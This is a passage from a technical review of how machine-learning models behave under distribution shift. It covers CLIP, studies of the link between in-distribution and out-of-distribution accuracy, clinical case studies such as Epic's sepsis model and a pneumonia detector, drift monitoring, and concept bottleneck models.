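CLIP, OpenAI's network trained on 400 million images and their captions, was the first large departure from the line. It can classify images without training on labelled examples of the task. A user describes each class in words, and CLIP selects the description that best fits the image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that this "zero-shot" method shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts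 by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy, compared with 12 for most models trained on ImageNet.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, the variety of that data, captions in training, written descriptions in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains the network to match each image with its own caption.

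"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on captions makes models more robust. It recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then compared models trained on the photographs with this text to models trained on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. When accuracy under shift was plotted against ordinary accuracy, both sets of models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP, so the captions themselves added no effective robustness.

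Their second experiment kept a varied collection of images but removed most of the language. They started with 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. They trained a network on the photographs alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

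The other possible causes also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. Training on smaller random samples of the same data lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Contrastive training on ImageNet produced little or no effective robustness, and changing the written descriptions raised it only by making CLIP less accurate, as random answers would. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images from the web without paying people to label them.

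This is strong evidence against captions as the direct cause, but it doesn't show which kind of variety matters. The models in the two main comparisons also identified fewer than half of ImageNet photographs, so they were much weaker than the best CLIP models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question.

CLIP's small gap should also be interpreted with care, because ImageNet is the familiar distribution for models trained on it but not for CLIP. The gap therefore compares two test sets that are both somewhat unfamiliar to CLIP. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed CLIP's advantage on natural shifts but found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models on the benchmark's other tests.

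### Inverse patterns in a more varied set of models

Many models could fall on a straight line because they are similar to one another. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for models that earlier studies would have missed. They took ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained from different random starting points, and retrained only the last layer of each. They produced 1,000 models by varying the random seed and the length of training. They produced another 24,000 by training last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty whenever two members of a group responded to the same features.

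Among models trained from the same starting network, those that trained longer tended to gain accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lose it at the new one. The penalized models covered a much wider range and made the pattern obvious. In some plots, the two accuracies rose together up to a point, and then further gains at the familiar hospitals came with losses at the new one.

Teney and colleagues then showed how a study could miss this inverse pattern. When they plotted only the ordinary models with the longest training, with all ten starting networks together, the pattern disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, with nearly equal ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. Testing many network designs doesn't solve the problem, because different designs can learn much the same features.

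Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, without using the penalty. In one, a model sorts the abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects and is tested on abstracts from a different period. Another is Waterbirds, where the pattern is less surprising because the designers built the shortcut into the dataset. These results show that higher ID accuracy doesn't always help, but they acknowledge that they can't estimate how often it hurts. They recommend tracking accuracy on several distributions, since a researcher who keeps only the models with the highest ID accuracy discards any with lower ID accuracy but greater robustness.

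### Noisy labels can reverse the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found one set of conditions that produces the inverse pattern. They trained more than 400 networks to recognize 30 kinds of object in satellite images, using data in which geographic region was a shortcut. In some runs, they also corrupted labels with a probability of 50%.

| Labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
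|---|---|---|
| Clean | Complete | Positive |
| Noisy | Complete | Negative |
| Noisy | Incomplete | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The shortcut turned the relation negative only when the networks also fit every wrong label. Stopping training early, using smaller networks or penalizing large weights kept it positive. Similarly, on Colored MNIST the relation was positive at low levels of label noise and negative at higher levels.

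The explanation is that no real feature of an image accounts for a wrong label, so a network has to memorize it using irrelevant details. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 irrelevant features, and a shift moves each of them by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction. Together they lower the score by 5, enough to turn a correct answer with a score of 2 into a wrong one. In general, if the classifier uses n irrelevant features, the probability of such an error is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

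Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the irrelevant features, γ is the average harmful movement, C is the highest score, and σ describes how much the movement varies. The bound applies when the total movement is large enough to cancel the highest score (nγτ ≥ C). With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, C = 2 and σ = 1, the error rate is at least 22% for n = 50 irrelevant features and at least 99% for n = 100.

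More data can make this worse because, at a fixed noise rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. However, the satellite experiment is an extreme case, because few useful datasets have labels that unreliable.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the harmful shift

Models can use shortcuts, yet many benchmarks show a linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because most benchmarks don't include the shift they are supposed to test. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses collapsed lungs as an example. Many X-rays of the condition show a chest tube, which doctors insert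 after diagnosing it, so a model can learn to look for the tube.

Suppose we test this model at a second hospital that also takes most of its X-rays after treatment. The tube still helps identify the disease there, so models that rely on it do well at both hospitals, and the points on the plot fall along a line. Relying on the tube does harm only among patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

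An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, stated that a useful test requires correlations without a causal basis to reverse in the new data or become much less informative. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues proved that when a benchmark meets their conditions, the strong positive line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on the new data disappears. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed it. This could explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method that clearly beat ordinary training in DomainBed, since removing shortcuts helps little where the shortcuts still work.

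*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends prioritizing benchmarks where ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift do not follow a line, and not averaging results across datasets with and without this pattern. It also suggests looking for events that naturally change correlations in the data, such as a pandemic.

Their argument shows that a benchmark with a strong line is a poor test of reliance on shortcuts. Such a benchmark can still help a developer who wants to know how accurate a model will be at a typical new hospital. But we can't tell from the line whether harmful reversals are rare in practice or merely missing from the data researchers collected. If researchers used only benchmarks with reversals, they would learn how models perform under reversals but not how often reversals occur.

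### Searching for hidden failures

A harmful shift may also be present in a benchmark but hidden by the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for it. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each OOD example, with a 1 where the model is right and a 0 where it is wrong. Here is a small invented case:

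| Model | ID accuracy | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | All six | Images 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0% |

Over all six images, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. On images 5 and 6, it falls.

With real data, there are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives every example a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to

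minimize corr(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy weighted by s) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation across models after the probit transformation. It is −1 when the points lie exactly on a falling line and +1 when they lie exactly on a rising one. The second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S, the number of examples the researcher wants to select.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. Their detailed results list a weaker −0.46 for that subset size, but −0.83 for 50,000 images, so the main finding of a negative correlation on a large part of the test set holds despite the discrepancy.

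The next table uses the detailed results to show, for each dataset, the largest reported subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The last column uses only the models' rank order, so a few extreme models can't determine it.

| Test set | Correlation, all examples | Examples selected | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
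| Online comments (CivilComments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The evidence is strongest for the X-rays and the online comments. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably produce the negative figure.

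### Would a search always find such a subset?

One objection is that anyone who searches thousands of images for a negative correlation will find one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran several checks relevant to this objection.

They first drew random subsets of the same sizes. On 55,000 random X-rays, the correlation was 0.84, so using fewer images doesn't reverse it. But this doesn't answer the objection, because drawing a random subset involves no search.

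A better check is to test the subset on models not used in the search. The researchers used 60% of the models to select the examples, another 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. If the search had exploited accidental errors by particular models, the pattern should have disappeared in the new ones. They also searched with some families of network design and tested on others. On the X-rays, this weakened the negative correlation but didn't change their conclusion. The PACS result also suggests that the pattern isn't just a product of the search, since a search that could always succeed would have found more than 6% of the sketches.

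They also selected the examples that the most models got wrong, to see whether OODSelect was just finding difficult images. The correlation for these was usually near zero, though it was 0.84 for the hardest 55,000 X-rays. But the difference between the two kinds of selection is less clear in smaller subsets. The hardest 7,500 X-rays had a correlation of −0.44. For the hardest 2,500 images from hospital 5, the rank correlation was −0.74, while OODSelect's subset of that size had 0.26. On VLCS, the correlation was −0.40 for OODSelect's 750 photographs and −0.25 for the hardest 750, a difference well within the margin of error.

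These checks make it unlikely that the X-ray result is a coincidence, but they don't establish that shortcuts cause it. The held-out models learned from the same training data as the others, so they would share any systematic error. Wrong labels in the test set could cause such an error. If a label omits a disease that the X-ray shows, a good model is marked wrong for detecting it, while a poor one may be marked right because it missed it.

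A minority of the selected X-rays could also produce the negative correlation, so it doesn't follow that better models do worse on three quarters of the X-rays. In the invented example, the models' accuracies on images 1, 5 and 6 together are 67%, 67% and 33%, so the correlation is negative even though the better models do better on image 1. Correlation also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy the better models lose.

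Knowing what the selected images have in common would help. The share of X-rays without any abnormality was almost the same in the subset as in the full set, 39% against 38%, so a change in label frequency isn't the explanation. The subset differed in the patients' sex and race, in the presence of medical devices, and in one category of lung-lining conditions, which rose from 61% to 68%. These differences are clues, but none describes the subset well. When the researchers asked AI models to describe the selected images in other datasets, the answers were inconsistent, and one suggestion for VLCS, a dataset of ordinary photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was "x-ray or radiographic".

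The researchers held out models but not images, so the search always used the labels of the images it selected. A stronger test would turn a clue into a rule, such as "X-rays with a visible chest tube", and apply it to patients from another hospital without further search. If more accurate models did worse on those patients too, and removing the tube from the images changed the models' answers, that would be much better evidence of a shortcut.

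## Observations of deployed systems

Deployed models are exposed to whatever changes occur, not just shifts chosen in advance for a benchmark, and their errors affect people. The best-documented cases come from hospitals, whose records usually show what eventually happened to each patient.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model drew on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

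*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, which had not supplied training data. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

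Distribution shift doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies. Singh also says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

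The timing of the scores matters even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations and varied only which scores it counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
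| Scores before any sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order once they suspect sepsis. An antibiotic order is therefore a shortcut, like the chest tube in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Early scores are also based on less data, so reliance on treatment may explain only part of the fall to 0.47.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared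 with 7% to 14% for the first version. All four health systems had tuned the new model, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from a better design and how much from local data.

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

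Changing the definition of sepsis can affect the result about as much as changing the hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the usual research definition and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. That range of 0.09 is nearly as wide as the 0.10 across the four health systems. Weekly checks over almost six months showed no decline.

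### A pneumonia detector that recognized hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a research network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested on X-rays from Indiana.

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
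| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 in Indiana, but it did no better than 0.815 within either of the hospitals it had trained on. The pooled score was too high because radiologists had reported pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without it. A rule that ranked images only by hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

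Zech and colleagues also tested whether this imbalance changed what a network learned. They built training sets with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and varied how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the rate was 5% at each, the AUROC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut raised the score at the training hospitals and apparently lowered it in Indiana, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and its scores have margins of about 0.09 either way.

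A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the tokens would not remove the shortcut. If the training data has the same rate of a disease at each hospital, identifying the hospital no longer helps a model predict that disease.

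Researchers have since tried many ways to make such models ignore which hospital an image came from. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 82 studies that apply causal ideas to the problem. The reviewers conclude that it remains unclear when these methods can reliably find mechanisms that stay the same across hospitals, and they warn that strong invariance penalties may erase real differences between groups of patients. The X-ray subsets that OODSelect found suggest that newer models may still rely on shortcuts.

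### The COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic changed hospitals' patients and procedures within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the loss of healthier patients would raise the share even if the model behaved as before, but it can't explain the rise in the number of alerts. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have accurately reflected how ill the patients were. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained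 of too many.

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of a research model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital in Southampton, England, will admit. Its AUROC was 0.856 on 37,367 visits before the pandemic and 0.826 on 4,726 visits during it. In the first weeks of the pandemic, the patient population had already changed, but the AUROC had not clearly fallen.

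Precision, another common measure, is the share of predicted admissions that are correct. It rose because a larger share of the patients needed admission. Suppose a model flags 75% of patients who need admission and 20% of those who don't. If 30% of patients need admission, 62% of the flags are correct. If the model then gets worse and flags 25% of patients who don't need admission, but half of all patients now need it, 75% of the flags are correct. A hospital that tracked only precision would have concluded that the model had improved.

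### Noticing a shift when labels are late

Checking accuracy requires true labels, which may take months to arrive. A bank, for example, may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) explains that a check on the inputs can run immediately, while a check that needs labels can't cover cases more recent than the latest labelled ones.

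Many organizations therefore monitor the inputs, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of current practice, describes such measures as stand-ins for accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which concerns commercial software for tasks such as fraud detection and product ranking, reports that these measures correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance. In a simulation with 22 input features, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found that one input monitor raised occasional alarms before anything had changed, and another never raised any, although the model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A check based on labels caught the fall soon after it began if labels arrived immediately, but never caught it during the simulation if they took months or years to arrive, as mental-health outcomes can.

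Input monitoring works better for some shifts than for others. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital. Their monitor compared the model's outputs for new patients with its outputs for earlier ones, which requires no labels. It detected a change in the number of BNP tests (blood tests for heart failure) that one hospital ran. After that change, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The monitor found no shift between earlier years and the pandemic period as a whole, but it detected one in April 2020 when it used a 14-day window. During the pandemic, retraining the model whenever the monitor detected a shift worked better than leaving it unchanged.

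A calibrated model's average confidence also estimates its accuracy without labels, but it may stay high when fraudsters change their methods and accuracy falls. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a study of monitoring for systems such as card-fraud detectors, warns that such estimates typically become too optimistic when P(Y|X) shifts, which is when users most need them.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model that predicts 30-day survival could track how well it predicts 5-day survival, as an early warning. Experts can also label a random sample of recent cases. If a model is right on 90% of 200 sampled cases, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a small decline could go unnoticed. Rare conditions need larger or more selective samples, because only about seven of 200 random patients would have sepsis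 at the 3.3% rate in the four health systems.

None of these checks identifies the cause by itself. A software fault that records amounts in cents instead of dollars can raise the error rate, and so can a real change in customers' behaviour. The fault needs to be repaired, and retraining on the corrupted data could make the problem worse.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Even labels that arrive quickly can mislead, because people act on a model's predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop a complication without extra care. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the complications. The records then show 20 complications among the flagged patients, so the share of correct alerts appears to be 20% instead of 40%. More effective treatment would lower the measured share further.

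Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derived a correction:

corrected share = observed share − (effect of the model on the overall complication rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model lowers the overall rate by 2 percentage points and flags 10% of patients, so the corrected share is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40. The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of how much the treatment helps. An unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients would bias that estimate. Hospitals could instead withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients, which gives data unaffected by the alerts but may put those patients at risk.

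Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to die, more of those patients will die and the predictions will appear correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still discriminate well after deployment. A milder version of the problem affects sepsis models, because the usual research definition counts only patients who received antibiotics and a culture test, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this had little effect on their results, since recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the new version was introduced. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

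### How the drops compare with benchmarks

| Case | AUROC, familiar or reported | AUROC, new conditions | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first version, Michigan | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | Different definition and timing of sepsis |
| Pneumonia detector, Indiana | 0.931 | 0.815 | Pooled score rewarded recognizing the hospital |
| Southampton admissions, pandemic | 0.856 | 0.826 | Patients and procedures changed together |

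Neither of the first two drops isolates the effect of new conditions on a model's skill, though both look as large as many on benchmarks. The Southampton comparison isolates it better because the model, hospital and outcome stayed the same. The model's AUROC fell by 0.030, within the range of 0.003 to 0.060 that Loza and colleagues measured for tabular foundation models. The drop seems small for such an upheaval, but AUROC doesn't reflect any loss of calibration or need for a new threshold, so the figure isn't directly comparable with losses of accuracy such as the 23 points on Camelyon17.

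As on benchmarks, performance can fall much more for particular groups than it does on average. The fall of 0.26 in Toronto is an example, but it probably overstates the true effect because it was the largest among many diagnostic groups, some of them small.

Like WILDS, these cases can't show how often models fail, because field studies depend on someone having a reason to check a model and permission to publish the results. Michigan could test Epic's model because it held both the scores and the patients' records. Such access is rarer outside medicine. For example, one method for predicting when card-fraud detectors will deteriorate was developed on Mastercard data that other researchers can't obtain.

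## Experiments with concept bottleneck models: the case for predicting through named concepts

The pneumonia detector that learned to recognize hospitals was trained only to predict the diagnosis, so it could use any feature that helped. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the input can affect the answer only through named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this older design for modern networks and tested it on bird photographs and knee X-rays.

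### How the model works

A CBM has two parts. The encoder g turns an input x into scores for k concepts, and the predictor f turns those scores into a label:

prediction = f(g(x))

Each training example needs concept labels as well as the usual label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and separately fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimizing the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training.

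The birds come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Paid online workers who were not bird experts had marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape. They often disagreed, for instance about whether a belly was red or reddish brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same concept labels. They kept the 112 concepts present in at least ten species.

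Suppose a photograph shows a black-billed cuckoo. The encoder gives "black bill" a probability of 30%, "yellow bill" 70% and "white belly" 95%. In a simplified predictor, the score for black-billed cuckoo is 4 × black bill + white belly, and the score for yellow-billed cuckoo is 4 × yellow bill + white belly. The scores are 2.15 and 3.75, so the model wrongly predicts yellow-billed cuckoo. A birdwatcher who can see that the bill is black sets "black bill" to 1 and "yellow bill" to 0. The scores become 4.95 and 0.95, so the model now predicts black-billed cuckoo.

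Such a correction is called a concept intervention. On the knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so they simulate an expert who never makes a mistake. Independently trained models gained the most, probably because their predictors had learned from true concept values. One joint model with a small λ did slightly worse when it received the true values, so its concept scores no longer matched their names.

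### Why named concepts might resist a shortcut

Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, state two conditions under which concepts C protect a model from a shortcut S, such as the type of X-ray scanner:

1. Changing S and nothing else leaves C the same.
2. Given C, S adds no information about the label: P(Y|C,S) = P(Y|C).

If both conditions hold, a new scanner changes neither the concept scores nor the rule that links them to the diagnosis. Testing either condition requires knowing what the shortcut is.

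Koh and colleagues give a reason to expect the encoder to come closer to the first condition than an ordinary network would. Suppose each species has its own background and 40 species have black wings. An ordinary network could identify any one of these species by its background alone. To predict black wings from backgrounds, the encoder would have to learn all 40, whereas the wings themselves look much the same in every species.

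Even if this argument is right about which rule is easier to learn, the shortcut remains in the data. All birds of a species have the same concept labels, so the background still determines every concept in the training set, and a large network could memorize which backgrounds go with black wings.

### Birds on shuffled backgrounds

To test the argument, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its CUB photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using a different kind of place for each species. For the test, they shuffled which species went with which place, so robins might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test.

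| Model | Label error, original photographs | Label error, shuffled backgrounds | Concept error, original photographs | Concept error, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

On shuffled backgrounds, the bottleneck models' error rates were 13 to 15 points lower than the standard model's, although they were 2 to 7 points higher on the original photographs. That is a large benefit, but the bottleneck models still misidentified nearly half of the birds on shuffled backgrounds, probably because their concept encoders relied on the background to some extent. A concept error of 7% means about eight wrong concepts per bird instead of four. That is a high error rate, because only about one concept in ten is present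 on average, so an encoder that always answered "absent" would have an error of only about 10%.

The bottleneck may not account for all of the improvement, because the CBMs also learned from concept labels that the standard model never received. Koh and colleagues trained another network to predict the concepts as a side task, without making its final prediction depend on them. This network had the lowest error on the original photographs, 16.2%, but the TravelingBirds comparison omits it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of the extra labels.

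Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. They think the result depends on the concepts and on the shift. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) tested a different shift by altering CUB images with a generator. The CBM's predictions were less robust than a standard model's, even though its concept scores changed little.

Later designs have done better on TravelingBirds. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports an error of 41.6% for a model that also learns how concepts relate to one another. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that a probabilistic CBM beat their own new design on the shuffled backgrounds when the models had the full set of concepts and nobody corrected their concept predictions. They think the probabilistic model benefits from representing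 each concept the same way for every image, which keeps other information about the image from reaching the predictor.

Networks can also learn to rely less on the background without named concepts. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained networks to mask most regions of an image's internal representation before classifying the image. This improved accuracy on both TravelingBirds and Waterbirds, with no labels beyond the species or class.

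### Concepts without hand labels

Few datasets have concept labels, so many recent CBMs get their concepts from a language model and CLIP. The language model lists visual features that might distinguish the classes, such as "hooked seabird beak". CLIP turns each phrase and each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the concept's score is the cosine similarity of the two:

score = ⟨image, phrase⟩ / (‖image‖ × ‖phrase‖)

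The developer then trains only the predictor, usually a linear layer.

This changes the argument for robustness. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so a shortcut in the new training images can't affect the encoder, and the number of classes that share a concept no longer matters. But CLIP keeps whatever associations it learned from web data, and a generated concept list may include shortcuts such as "lake".

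Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, analysed how an unwanted association can affect a concept's score even when the concept's name doesn't mention it. They treated concepts and confounders as directions in CLIP's embedding space. If adding water to a picture moves its embedding by an amount a in the direction z, the score of a concept with direction c changes by a × ⟨c,z⟩ before rescaling. If the overlap ⟨c,z⟩ between "duck-like body" and "water" is 0.3, the score for "duck-like body" rises when water is present, whatever the bird looks like. They proved for a linear model that the resulting bias is proportional to this overlap and disappears only when the concept is perpendicular to every confounder.

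The researchers also tested a concept list that GPT-4 had proposed. They kept a concept only if its score varied enough between images and it lowered the estimated error, and they checked by hand that none of the concepts described the surroundings. The models learned to tell cats from dogs on training sets of 1,700 photographs in which outdoor cats and indoor dogs were rare. The concept model was more accurate than a linear layer on the full CLIP embedding, and the gap widened as the rare combinations became rarer. It was also more accurate in all 12 further tests with animals and vehicles in new settings, typically by more than 10 points. Both models used the same CLIP network, so the concept step seems to have helped. But the test can't show that an unscreened list would be robust, because the researchers already knew which shortcut to exclude.

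A phrase may also poorly describe what its score measures. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) found that a linear CBM for satellite images treated "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for "Sea & Lake". *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) considers concept detectors trained on one collection of images and used on another. It assumes that a concept's definition is the same in both, so it can drop the λ term from the Ben-David bound and use the divergence between the collections to estimate how unfaithful the detectors are. However, a stable definition of "streetlight" doesn't help if the detector responds to something else.

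### Deleting concepts and retraining

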